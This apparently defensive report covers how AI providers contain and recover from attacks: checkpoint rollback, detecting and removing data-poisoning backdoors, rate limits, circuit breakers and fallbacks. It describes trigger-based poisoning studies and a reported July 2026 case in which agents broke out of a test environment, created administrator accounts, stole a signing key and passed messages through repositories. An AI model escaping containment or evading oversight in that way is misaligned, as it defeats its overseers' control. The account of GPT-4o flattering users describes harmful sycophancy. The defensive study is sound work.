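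*SafeHarness* (2026) describes software that regularly saves an agent's files and memory together. When it confirms an attack, it automatically restores the latest copy and reduces the agent's privileges. It returns the privileges after a number of safe actions in a row, for example five. This suits an attack that takes effect as soon as it arrives. It would not have helped the wholesaler, whose poisoned price list had been in the index for two days, so the latest copy would have contained it.

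Parts that were saved together need not all be restored to the same date. Restoring old permissions is a particular risk because they may include access that the company has since withdrawn. *ACRFence* (2026), a study of how agents recover from saved states, cites a report of single-use access tokens that became available again after a restore. It is safer to give an agent only the permissions that appear in both the saved list and the current one.

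### The steps of a rollback

Suppose a retailer trains its customer-service model every night on that day's conversations. Monitoring flags that the model sends customers to a fraudulent website whenever they mention a certain brand of kettle. Rolling the model back would take six steps.

1. Software copies the weights, the other six parts and the logs, then pauses training and stops taking in new data.
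2. The team works out the earliest date on which the poison could have entered and chooses a checkpoint from before it.
3. The team confirms that the checkpoint is clean and that nobody has altered the file since.
4. The team sends 1% of customers to the restored model, then 10%, then everyone.
5. At each stage, the team asks about the kettle many times, because one good answer proves little, and tests ordinary questions as well.
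6. The team removes the poisoned conversations from the data collected since the checkpoint and trains the restored model on the rest.

*LLM Data Poisoning*, an open-source playbook, allows 30 minutes for pausing training, quarantining suspect sources and returning to the last checkpoint known to be good. Software can pause training on a weak alarm because customers won't notice. Pausing and quarantining within 30 minutes is realistic if the tools are ready. Choosing a checkpoint is harder to speed up, so returning to one in that time is realistic only if someone already knows which checkpoint is good.

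To confirm that a checkpoint is unaltered, the team can compare its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, with one recorded when the company saved it. The record must be somewhere the attacker could not reach. A matching hash doesn't prove that the saved model was clean, and ordinary tests may not reveal a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a model fine-tuned on poisoned data scored about as well on standard tests as one fine-tuned on clean data.

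Researchers are working on ways to find an unknown trigger by examining the model alone. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides a set of poisoned models for testing such methods and tries four methods. Until one is dependable, the best evidence that a checkpoint is clean is that the company saved it before poisoned data could have reached it.

As with CrowdStrike's updates, moving customers in stages takes longer but exposes faults while they affect few customers. If the service answers 1,000 requests a minute and 1% of them go to the restored model, it will produce 600 answers in an hour, and a fault that affects one answer in 200 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. During that hour, 99% of customers are still using the poisoned model, so the retailer should block questions about the kettle before it starts the rollback.

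The last step can take longest. If the retailer needs a fraction r of a day to train on one day's data, then clearing a backlog of B days takes

Br / (1 − r) days

because new data keeps arriving. With a 15-day backlog and four hours of training for each day's data, the model catches up in three days. At 12 hours for each day's data, it needs another 15.

### How far back to go

Suppose the retailer saves a checkpoint at the end of every day. The flag comes on day 20, and the team traces the problem to conversations that entered the training data at some point between day 6 and day 9. The day 6 checkpoint may already contain the poison, so the latest one that is certainly safe is from day 5. Restoring it loses 15 days of updates. In general, if the poison entered no earlier than day E and the flag comes on day F, the loss is

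F − E + 1 days

Further investigation can reduce the loss. If the team can tell from the logs that the poison entered on day 9, it can restore the day 8 checkpoint and lose only 12 days. Without that evidence, restoring day 8 is too risky. If the poison was equally likely to have entered on each of the four days, the day 8 checkpoint has a 75% chance of containing it.

The team also needs to still have the day 5 checkpoint. If the retailer keeps only the latest 14 checkpoints, the oldest one on day 20 is from day 7, and every copy may be poisoned. A company should therefore keep checkpoints for longer than the longest dwell time it considers likely, to allow for uncertainty about when the attack began.

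Storage is affordable for many models. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so 90 daily copies need 12.6 terabytes. A company that keeps daily copies for a month and weekly copies for the rest of a year needs only about 80 copies, but may lose up to six more days of updates if it rolls back to a weekly copy. To continue training from a checkpoint, it should also save the optimiser state, the running figures that the training software keeps for each weight, which can take up more space than the weights. Souly and colleagues could restart the training of an open model, Pythia, from its halfway point because its developers had published the code, checkpoints and optimiser states.

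If the team knows the trigger, it can test old checkpoints for the backdoor. It can search 15 checkpoints in about four tests by testing the middle one, then repeating the process on whichever half contains the change. This shows when the backdoor began to work, which may be later than when poisoned data first entered training. In Souly and colleagues' main experiments, 100 poisoned documents failed to plant a backdoor and 250 succeeded. A checkpoint trained on the first 100 might therefore pass every test, and the backdoor could then appear when the team resumed training on data that still contained the rest.

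An old checkpoint also lacks recent repairs. If the retailer's developers fixed a jailbreak on day 12, it will work again on the day 5 model, and the people who used it before may try it again. The company needs a list of the repairs made since each checkpoint so it can retest those weaknesses before moving customers to the old model. It can also keep its current filters in front of that model if the attacker hasn't tampered with them.

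### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive decisions. No attacker was involved. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how long it took to roll back a sycophantic model update. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored the model for two days, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version. The rollback took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

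OpenAI started the rollback about three days after the release was complete and took one day to carry it out. This was an easy case, because the company knew exactly when the problem had entered and had a recent version that worked. A company that suspects poisoning but doesn't know when it happened should expect to take longer. It can still follow OpenAI in taking a quick partial measure before the full rollback.

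An automatic trigger would probably not have made the decision to roll back faster. Before the release, some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the automatic tests looked good and a trial with a small group of users went well. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so a trigger would have had no failing result to act on.

### Knight Capital's failed rollback

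A hurried rollback made matters worse at Knight Capital, the trading firm whose losses O'Brien and colleagues cite to argue for speed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the market. A technician missed the eighth. The new code responded to a marker on certain orders, the same marker that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it, and a later change had disabled the part that detected when an order was complete.

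On 1 August, marked orders reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which bought and sold without stopping. Staff tried to fix this by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the marker, so the fault spread to them. In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. The SEC puts the eventual loss at over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute. O'Brien and colleagues give a slightly lower total.

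Knight had restored the old program while orders were still arriving in the new form. An AI company makes the same mistake if it restores an old model but leaves it connected to prompts, adapters and tools designed for the new one.

If Knight had tested the rollback by removing the new code from one server first, it would have had two faulty servers instead of eight. Disconnecting all eight servers from the market would have been better still, because Knight could have done that without knowing the cause. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident, and that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight's computers had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the Power Peg error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

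### Effects that a rollback can't undo

Even a perfect rollback changes only the company's own systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, separates three operations that people call rollback: reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and reversing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Rollback was the rarest capability in the systems it covered, and few could reverse outside effects. Most could not list the decisions an agent had based on a poisoned record, so a team wouldn't know what to repair.

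Rolling back a model does not undo what it has already done. Emails it sent stay in recipients' inboxes, and deleted files can be restored only if the company has a separate backup that the agent could not reach. The company cannot take back stolen medical records, but it can make stolen passwords and keys useless by replacing them. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man advises replacing every key and token that the compromised AI integration could have accessed.

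Rolling back an agent can make it repeat an action. Suppose an agent pays a bill and then crashes. A checkpoint from before the payment contains no record of it, so the restored agent pays again. A bank may reject a second request with the same reference number, but a language model can write a different number on its second attempt. *ACRFence* describes a dishonest payee who causes the crash on purpose. None of the 12 agent frameworks it surveyed guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once, and users of one of them reported that it had sent the same emails again.

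*ACRFence* proposes a log of irreversible actions that survives the rollback. Software consults this log before an agent repeats anything. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Planarian, a system that records a compensating action for every change it makes to a remote service and performs these actions during a rollback. For an order of office chairs, the compensating action might be a cancellation. The method works only if such an action exists and succeeds, and a supplier that has already shipped the chairs may refuse to cancel the order.

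Delaying an action is often easier than reversing it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that holding an agent's external actions until they were checked reduced irreversible mistakes. For example, if an agent's emails to new recipients are held for ten minutes, software can cancel them during that time.

### Checking data before a model uses it

Data validation can stop an attack before a model needs to be rolled back. Some checks are much faster than others, and the slower ones tend to look for subtler poisoned data.

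A company can begin with provenance, the record of who supplied a piece of data, when, and by what route. A digital signature adds proof that nobody has altered the data since the holder of a particular key signed it. Software can verify a signature in milliseconds, but the signed data may still be false. For example, an attacker who controls a supplier's account may be able to send a poisoned price list with a valid signature. Chen and colleagues reviewed 50 papers and found that research on agent security makes little use of signing, although signing is a mature technology. They also found little work on protecting agents' memory from tampering, where signatures could help by showing which agent wrote each note.

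Format and content checks are nearly as fast. Software can reject a file of the wrong type, strip out invisible text or hold any document that changes a supplier's bank details. The software must treat every file as hostile, because the July intrusion at Hugging Face began with a dataset that ran code on the machine processing it. The checks should run in a sandbox that holds no credentials.

Outlier tests look for examples that affect a model in an unusual way. One method, spectral signatures, runs each training example through a model and records its internal activity as a list of numbers, hᵢ. It then gives the example a score:

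sᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²

Here h̄ is the average over all examples and v is the direction in which they vary most. Poisoned examples that share a trigger may lie far from the average in that direction, so the defender removes the examples with the highest scores. *BhashaGuard* (2026) points out that researchers developed such methods mainly for image models, and that some require a rough estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. A defender rarely knows that amount. The method also needs a model that has already learned from the data, so it is better for cleaning a dataset before retraining than for screening documents as they arrive.

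Well-disguised poisoned data can pass several of these checks. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) planted examples of insecure code in the training data of a code-completion model. A standard code scanner missed disguised versions, a detector based on a language model was ineffective, and clustering the examples by the model's internal activity failed to separate the poisoned ones from the clean ones.

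A more direct test is to train a trial model on a new batch of data and compare it with one trained without the batch. This takes hours or days and misses anything the tests don't measure, just as OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy of its GPT-4o update. A backdoor is even harder to find because the trial model behaves normally until someone happens to use the trigger.

Quarantine gives the slow checks time to finish. The table shows roughly how long each check takes.

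| Check | Rough time | Can it run while a user waits? |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance and signature | Milliseconds | Yes |
| Format and simple content rules | Milliseconds | Yes |
| Reading by a language model | Seconds | Usually |
| Outlier test on a batch | Minutes to hours | No |
| Trial model | Hours to days | No |
| Quarantine | Instant to impose, hours or days to lift | Only to impose it |

Training data can usually wait, because a model is hardly worse if Monday's conversations aren't used for training until Wednesday. Documents for retrieval are more urgent. The wholesaler's staff may need a new price list the same morning, and a two-day quarantine would leave them quoting old prices. A compromise is to let the agent that answers questions read the list immediately, but prevent any agent from using it to change a supplier's record until an employee has checked it.

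### Why 250 documents are enough

Many researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a model's training data to poison it, so larger models, which train on more data, would require more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested this by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion weights, and their training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

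Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. Training on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest model did not protect the largest one.

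The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

For the largest model, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training data, so checking the share of bad data is almost useless. If clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones, which averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model trained on about 155 million documents. A rule that accepts up to 0.1% bad data would let through as many as 155,000 poisoned documents, about 600 times what the attacker needs. Inspectors reading at random would have to read nearly 1.9 million documents for a 95% chance of seeing even one that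 was poisoned.

Limiting the number of documents from each unvetted source works better than limiting their percentage of the training data, though an attacker may use several sources. A company can also search for rare phrases that recur in otherwise unrelated documents, because all 250 poisoned documents contained the same trigger, but a more careful attacker would vary the wording.

Small trial models become more useful because the study's smallest models learned the backdoor from as few documents as the largest. But the company must train them on data accumulated across batches. If an attacker spreads 250 poisoned documents over ten daily batches, each batch contains only 25, and a trial model trained on one batch would probably not learn the backdoor.

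Anthropic describes the backdoors in the study as simple and the behaviour they trigger as low-stakes. A backdoor that makes an agent steal data might need more examples. The team did not test models with more than 13 billion weights, or whether a backdoor planted in early training survives later safety training.

### Tracing and removing poison afterwards

If poisoned data gets past the checks, a team can try to find it from the harm it causes. CodeTracer, a tool built by Gao and colleagues, starts from one harmful piece of code that a user has reported. A language model describes what makes the code dangerous, a search finds the 500 most similar training files, and the language model then judges whether each file contains the same flaw.

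The researchers hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones for most attacks, and 140 for one. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, and each report took about 47 seconds and cost 33 cents. After the researchers removed the files CodeTracer had found, the attacks succeeded no more than 3% of the time. In one test, CodeTracer also wrongly flagged 40 clean files as poisoned. Losing 40 files out of 80,000 does little harm to a model, but a company would need further evidence before banning the suppliers of flagged files.

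Tracing requires the original training data, which a company that downloaded its model won't have. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Patcher*, repair a model using only its weights, one reported failure and a small set of clean examples. Their method first looks for the trigger in the reported prompt by giving each token a score:

Sᵢ = ‖∂L/∂eᵢ‖

L measures how improbable the harmful answer is under the model, and eᵢ is the list of numbers that represents token i. A high score means a small change to eᵢ would greatly affect the chance of that answer. The method treats the high-scoring tokens as the trigger, then trains the model to refuse harmful requests with or without them, and penalises changes to its answers to harmless questions.

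Such a repair could save the retailer from losing 15 days of updates, but it deals only with the reported trigger, and an attacker may have planted others. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) removed one backdoor at a time from models with up to eight. In one model, removing the backdoor that switched its output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence still worked almost every time after the researchers removed backdoors of other types. A company that has removed one backdoor therefore can't assume that the model is clean.

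Further training on clean data doesn't remove a backdoor quickly either. In Bouger and colleagues' experiments, 20 steps of this training left the backdoors intact. Souly and colleagues trained for at least 1,700 steps and saw a backdoor weaken slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it.

Earlier methods for making a model forget particular data have had mixed results. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) concluded that they offered limited benefit over retraining. *MUBox* (2025) tested several on an image classifier and found that their success varied greatly with the type of attack, even though the defender knew which data was poisoned.

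Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining also fails if some of the poison remains in the data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which an attacker had manipulated 1% of the training data, and removing 80% of the manipulated examples and retraining was not enough. The 250-document result may explain why. If an attacker plants 1,250 documents and the team finds 80% of them, 250 are left. If the search missed only 3%, the attacker would have to plant more than 8,000 to leave 250.

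Attackers can also abuse the tracing by submitting an invented report of harmful output, which might trick a company into deleting good data. Gao and colleagues suggest that a person briefly review reports before anyone acts on them. Software can quarantine the suspect files in the meantime, and the review adds little delay because retraining takes hours or days.

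## What it takes to restrict a service safely

Repairing a poisoned model can take days, and meanwhile the provider has to decide how much of the service to leave running. The attack continues if it restricts too little, but switching everything off harms customers who have done nothing wrong.

### From slower access to a full stop

O'Brien and colleagues sort restrictions on an AI model into five groups: limits on who can use it, limits on how often, limits on its capabilities, limits on what it can be used for, and a complete shutdown. They separately discuss moving customers to a simpler model as a fallback. Revoking credentials, the standard response to a stolen password or key, isn't on their list. The table lists the main measures roughly from mildest to strongest. The times are estimates for a company that has already prepared each measure.

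| Measure | What it stops | Whom it hurts | How fast it works | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower access | Misuse on a large scale, such as mass phishing | Heavy users | Seconds | Raise the limit |
| Blocked accounts | Known attackers, until they open new accounts | Innocent customers, if the provider makes a mistake | Seconds to minutes | Unblock the account |
| Revoked credentials | Anyone using a stolen key or token | The owner, whose software stops too | Seconds, or whenever the token expires | Issue a new credential, never the old one |
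| Disabled tools or features | One kind of harmful action, such as sending email | Everyone who needs that feature | Seconds to minutes | Switch it on again after the repair |
| Simpler fallback model | Attacks that need the stronger model's abilities | Customers whose work needs them too | Minutes | Move customers back in stages |
| Full stop | Everything the service does | Everyone | Minutes, or days if nobody knows where every copy runs | Restart in stages after testing |

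The order can change. Slightly slowing every customer's access may do less harm than revoking a single hospital's credential. The right measure also depends on the attack. Disabling the payment tool would have protected the wholesaler, and staff could still have asked another agent about prices. Slowing access would not have helped, because the attack needed only one payment to the wrong account.

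Blocking accounts works only if the provider can tell attackers from customers. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who reach a model through another company's app may be hard to identify. If an attacker uses such an app, blocking the app's account cuts off all its users. Tech Policy Press (2024) suggests admitting only approved users when a team can't identify the attackers.

Attackers may then try to take over the approved accounts. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat the filters on another company's model. The company considers keeping the service open only to approved customers, but withdraws the model completely because the attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts.

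Revoking a credential may not take effect immediately. Some services accept a token until it expires without checking with the issuer that it is still valid, so a stolen one-hour token may keep working for the rest of the hour. OpenAI says that agents in the July intrusion obtained tokens for its package server that lasted a year. Jenkins and colleagues describe a similar problem with users' consent. If a user withdraws permission halfway through a task, another agent may carry on as if the permission still applied. Software is therefore safer if it checks an agent's permission immediately before each important action, rather than once at the start of a task.

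Disabling a feature can break more than the provider intends. Reducing a model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, makes long tasks harder for an attacker. But any customer's prompt that exceeds the new limit will fail, so a law firm's contract checker might stop working while a short malicious request still succeeds.

A full stop can mean withdrawing the model from the market, cutting power to the computers that run it, or destroying the model. Withdrawal is the easiest to reverse. Cutting power may erase evidence held in memory, and destroying the model is irreversible, so a company should normally have people make both decisions.

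### How a rate limit buys time

A common kind of rate limit gives each account a reserve of b requests and adds r more each minute until the reserve is full again. In t minutes, an account can make at most

N = b + rt

requests. With a reserve of 100 and ten more a minute, an attacker can make at most 700 requests in an hour. If the provider cuts the refill to one a minute, the maximum falls to 160.

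Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 requests to copy a customer database. This takes at least 90 minutes at the original limit and 15 hours at the lower one. If the attack begins at midnight under the lower limit, someone who arrives at nine can still stop it before the attacker has everything, but the attacker may already have made 640 requests.

Of the 160 requests an attacker can make in the first hour, 100 come from the reserve. If software empties the reserve when it cuts the refill, the attacker can make only 60. But the reserve also protects ordinary customers from false alarms. After the refill is cut, a customer who sends five requests a minute draws four a minute from the reserve and notices nothing for 25 minutes. If a reviewer dismisses the alarm within that time, the customer never notices the restriction. Software can therefore cut the refill on weak evidence and leave the reserve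 alone until the evidence is stronger.

Tech Policy Press says that limits of this kind can allow time for analysis. They are much less useful if one request can do the harm or if the attacker has many accounts. With 50 accounts, an attacker can make 8,000 requests an hour at the lower limit, 11 times as many as one account could make before the limit was cut. Each new account also comes with a full reserve, so opening one a minute provides 6,000 requests an hour from the reserves alone.

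A provider can start new accounts with an empty reserve and apply one limit to all accounts that share a payment card. It can also cap the whole service. O'Brien and colleagues list caps on the total number of users and on the number of applications built on a model. A cap on total requests applies no matter how many accounts the attacker opens, but the attacker may use up most of it and leave little for customers. The provider can reduce this problem by setting aside part of the cap for established customers.

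### Circuit breakers in software

A software circuit breaker cuts off a service automatically and then tests whether it can safely resume. Normally the breaker is closed and requests pass through, as current flows through a closed electrical circuit. If too many requests fail or look suspicious, the breaker opens and refuses every request for a set time. It then becomes half-open and lets a few requests through. If these go well, the breaker closes and normal service resumes; otherwise it opens again.

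Engineers use circuit breakers mainly to handle faults. A broken database usually fails the half-open test too, so passing the test is good evidence that it has recovered. But an attacker can behave well for a few minutes and start again once the breaker closes. After an attack, the half-open test should therefore include a replay of the attack. The wholesaler could give its payments agent ten test invoices, one with the false account number, before letting it pay real ones.

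The test for restoring a service must also be stricter than the test for cutting it off, or the breaker may switch back and forth. Suppose software examines requests in batches of 100, one batch a minute, and opens the breaker if five or more look suspicious. It keeps examining requests while refusing them. If 5% of all requests are suspicious, about 56% of batches will reach five by chance. If the breaker closed whenever a batch fell below five, it would change state about every two minutes. Customers would keep losing the service mid-task, and the attacker would still get in nearly half the time.

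Now suppose the breaker closes only after three batches in a row with at most one suspicious request each. While 5% of requests are suspicious, the chance that three batches in a row all pass is about one in 20,000. If the share falls to 0.5%, the chance rises to 75%, so the service usually returns within a few minutes.

O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for restoring any model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, ideally with testing by outsiders, so good statistics alone aren't enough. They also warn that contracts guaranteeing a minimum uptime may push a company to restore a model too soon, and recommend that these contracts include exceptions for emergencies.

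### The five-second trading pause of 6 May 2010

Stock exchanges have used automatic pauses for years. The best-known example comes from the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, investigated it together, and *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes their report at length.

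At 2:32 p.m., a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on an index of American shares, worth about $4.1 billion in total. The program adjusted its selling speed to the volume of trading and ignored the price. By 2:45:28, buyers' waiting orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's software then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to recover.

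The pause was designed to stop a chain reaction, in which falling prices trigger automatic sell orders that push prices down further. It took effect when such a chain would have moved the price by more than six index points, or about 0.6%. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through. The exchange then set the reopening price with the same kind of auction it used at the start of each trading day.

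The pause didn't depend on knowing what caused the crash. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the joint findings to 30 September, almost five months later. An AI provider can copy parts of this design by holding an agent's payments before anyone knows why they look wrong, letting customers cancel requests during the hold, and restarting under controlled conditions.

The crash also showed the limits of pausing one product. Traders had passed the selling pressure from the futures market to the share market before the pause, and many individual shares and funds kept falling after it. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Attacks on AI agents can also spread between connected services, and Jenkins and colleagues argue that containment has to account for the network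 around an agent as well as the agent itself.

A five-second pause is also less useful against an attacker than in a falling market. It can calm a market because some traders will want to buy at the low price once they have had time to look, but an attacker can simply wait. Five seconds is too short for a person to inspect an agent, although software could run a second check. Traders lose little in a five-second pause, whereas an AI provider may have to keep a service closed for hours.

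Even in finance, a short pause may not be enough. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds could be too short after major news. On 9 April 2025, a tariff announcement triggered several pauses in share-index futures on the same exchange's trading platform, according to Databento, a market-data company. An attack can also trip a breaker repeatedly if its cause remains. A provider could therefore make a second trip within an hour start a longer stop and call a person.

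### Fallbacks for people who depend on the service

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for science, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that few other products depended on either model by then. Withdrawing a widely used model is harder, so they recommend agreeing on a fallback beforehand. The fallback could be continued access for approved users, an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff.

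One customer may need several fallbacks. A hospital could plan as follows.

| Use of the AI service | What happens if it stops | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising patients' notes | Doctors lose time | Doctors read the full notes |
| Booking appointments | Patients can't get appointments | Receptionists take calls, urgent cases first |
| Warning about drug interactions | A doctor may prescribe a dangerous combination | Older software on the hospital's own computers |
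| Ordering supplies through a supplier's agents | Orders may be lost or duplicated | A buyer gets a list of unfinished orders |

When the check for drug interactions isn't running, the screen should show this clearly, because a doctor who sees no warning may assume that the combination is safe.

A human fallback also needs enough staff. If the booking assistant handles 600 calls a day and each would take a receptionist five minutes, the hospital needs 50 hours of staff time a day to replace it. Two receptionists working eight hours each can take about a third of the calls. The hospital therefore has to decide beforehand which calls matter most, and practise the fallback.

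Agents run by another company may keep retrying failed requests and overload the service just as it restarts. Their developers can prevent this by making the agents wait longer after each failure. The provider can also tell the agents clearly that it has suspended the service, so they can stop at a safe point and hand unfinished work to a person.

An earlier model is a poor fallback if it has the same weakness. In the earlier scenario, in which a model hijacks requests meant for its other copies, the company checks older models for the same behaviour before bringing them back. A fallback can also fail if it uses the same password or server as the main service.

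O'Brien and colleagues want providers to write fallbacks into their contracts and, in an emergency, to contact customers with safety-critical uses first. Contacting a hospital is difficult if it bought its assistant from a software firm and the AI provider doesn't know that the hospital uses its model. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that some customers will build inadequate fallbacks whatever the contract says. A short planned outage once a year would show which customers have a fallback that works. The paper suggests that for some uses, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, it may be safer to limit the role of AI from the start than to rely on a fallback.

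### How OpenAI contained its agents in July 2026

OpenAI used nearly the whole range of restrictions after discovering that its agents had broken out of their test environment. Responders began stopping the tests on the evening of 19 July, and the other restrictions took another ten days.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 July, first hours | Disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and shut down six groups of programs that they had started |
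| 20 July, later | Blocked the ExploitGym test from running at all, denied research workloads outbound network access, and cut them off from the package server |
| By 23 July | Reported that it had shut down everything using the family of internal research models involved, and locked down the weights |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which it had since found running with little traffic |

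Stopping the current tests and preventing new ones were separate jobs. OpenAI began stopping the current tests on 19 July but did not fully block new ones until 20 July. Blocking ExploitGym also did not stop the models from running in other work, so OpenAI had to find and stop those runs separately.

Removing accounts has a similar weakness. Agents had stolen the key that the package server used to sign its credentials, so anyone with it could create a new administrator credential after responders deleted the old account. A team in this position has to replace the signing key as well, or disconnect the server, as OpenAI did.

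The checkpoint that OpenAI shut down on 29 July is the clearest sign that the company lacked a complete list of what was running. It was discovered after OpenAI had reported that the whole model family was shut down. OpenAI doesn't explain how it missed the checkpoint, but a search that started with the busiest workloads could easily have overlooked it. OpenAI also doesn't explain what training and use remained to stop on 25 July if everything had shut down by 23 July. It reports no harm from the checkpoint, but another missed checkpoint could have continued the attack.

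An AI company needs an inventory of every model, copy, test, account and credential before an incident. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues recommended recording who can access each model, which partners hold the full model and where each copy runs. A list that staff update by hand will soon be wrong, because a researcher can copy a checkpoint and start it in minutes. The list would be more reliable if the company's computers could run only the models on it. Responders could then stop every copy of a model by removing one entry. OpenAI took a step toward this when it moved the affected checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations.

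The restrictions caused little disruption by industry standards. Only a small number of employees used the main model, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products. If the same search had involved a public model, OpenAI would have had to choose between a long outage and leaving unknown copies running.

OpenAI was also more careful about restarting than it had been on 7 July, when it resumed the tests and the agents got out again within a day. It now approves each workload separately, with extra monitoring and limits on network access. Even the less risky hacking tests did not resume automatically.

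### Weights that others already hold

A company can restrict a model only while it controls the weights. Even a large model can fit on a portable drive, and anyone who has a copy and suitable computers can run it without an account, a rate limit or a filter. Tech Policy Press calls the ability to apply these restrictions to models with public weights "minimal or non-existent". Revoking a thief's access prevents further theft, but the thief can still use any weights already copied.

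A company that shares its weights with business partners can at least require them by contract to apply the same restrictions. For public or stolen weights, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could help find and shut down harmful deployments, because they own most of the computing power needed to run large models for many users. But cloud companies can't stop people who run the model on machines of their own. In the leaked-model scenario, the company under attack could withdraw only its own model, so the attackers still had the leaked one.

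## Whether an AI model can be trusted to run the response

A company that can hold payments, restore old models and restrict accounts still has to decide who or what chooses between these measures during an attack. A fixed rule always triggers the same measure, such as holding any payment to an unconfirmed account. A language model can instead read the evidence, decide what is happening and choose a measure that nobody specified for that case.

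### What a model could add to fixed rules

A fixed rule acts in milliseconds and does the same thing every time, so a company can test it and know the worst it can do. But it often misses unfamiliar attacks. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a 200-person company with computer systems modelled on Google's published designs. Rules tuned to known types of attack detected 85% of those attacks, but only 22% of attacks of types that Canale wrote later.

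A model might recognise an unfamiliar attack from its context. The wholesaler's payment rule can't stop an agent from emailing the customer database to a stranger, but a model reading the agent's log might notice that the email was unrelated to the employee's question and cut off the agent's email access.

In *Tackling Cyberattacks through AI-based Reactive Systems*, Bernardez Molina, Gómez Mármol and Nespoli (2023) reviewed 22 publications on AI that responds to attacks. They hoped such systems would quickly pick the best combination of countermeasures, but found the field underdeveloped and still heavily dependent on people. They also list unpredictability as a risk, because an AI system may act in ways that depart from its intended goal. Even on a small scale, models are less predictable than rules. Canale found that Google's Gemini 4 did not always answer the same way twice, even at a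 temperature of zero, the setting meant to minimise variation.

### An agent that responds to its own incidents

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, tested a mixed design in which people write the rules and the agent applies them. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a remedy. The trigger names a tool, such as the one that runs Python code, and the agent carries out the check only after using that tool. The check describes an incident in ordinary language, for example that a sensitive file has been copied into an unprotected folder. The remedy is what the agent must do in response, in this case delete the copy and confirm that no other sensitive files are exposed. The agent then abandons its task and writes a new preventive rule, which blocks similar plans before the agent acts on them.

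The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 to run three kinds of agent. A code agent wrote and ran programs, an embodied agent handled household objects in a simulation, and a computer-use agent worked in a web browser. All three received risky tasks from existing benchmarks, and the researchers counted only the tasks in which the agent caused an incident.

| | Code agent | Embodied agent | Computer-use agent |
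|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 567 | 143 | 47 |
| Detected with rules written by people | 96% | 100% | 94% |
| Average time to check | 7 seconds | 9 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Average time to respond | 11 seconds | 22 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Average time to write a preventive rule | 49 seconds | 94 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Detected with rules written by a model | 85% | 96% | 89% |

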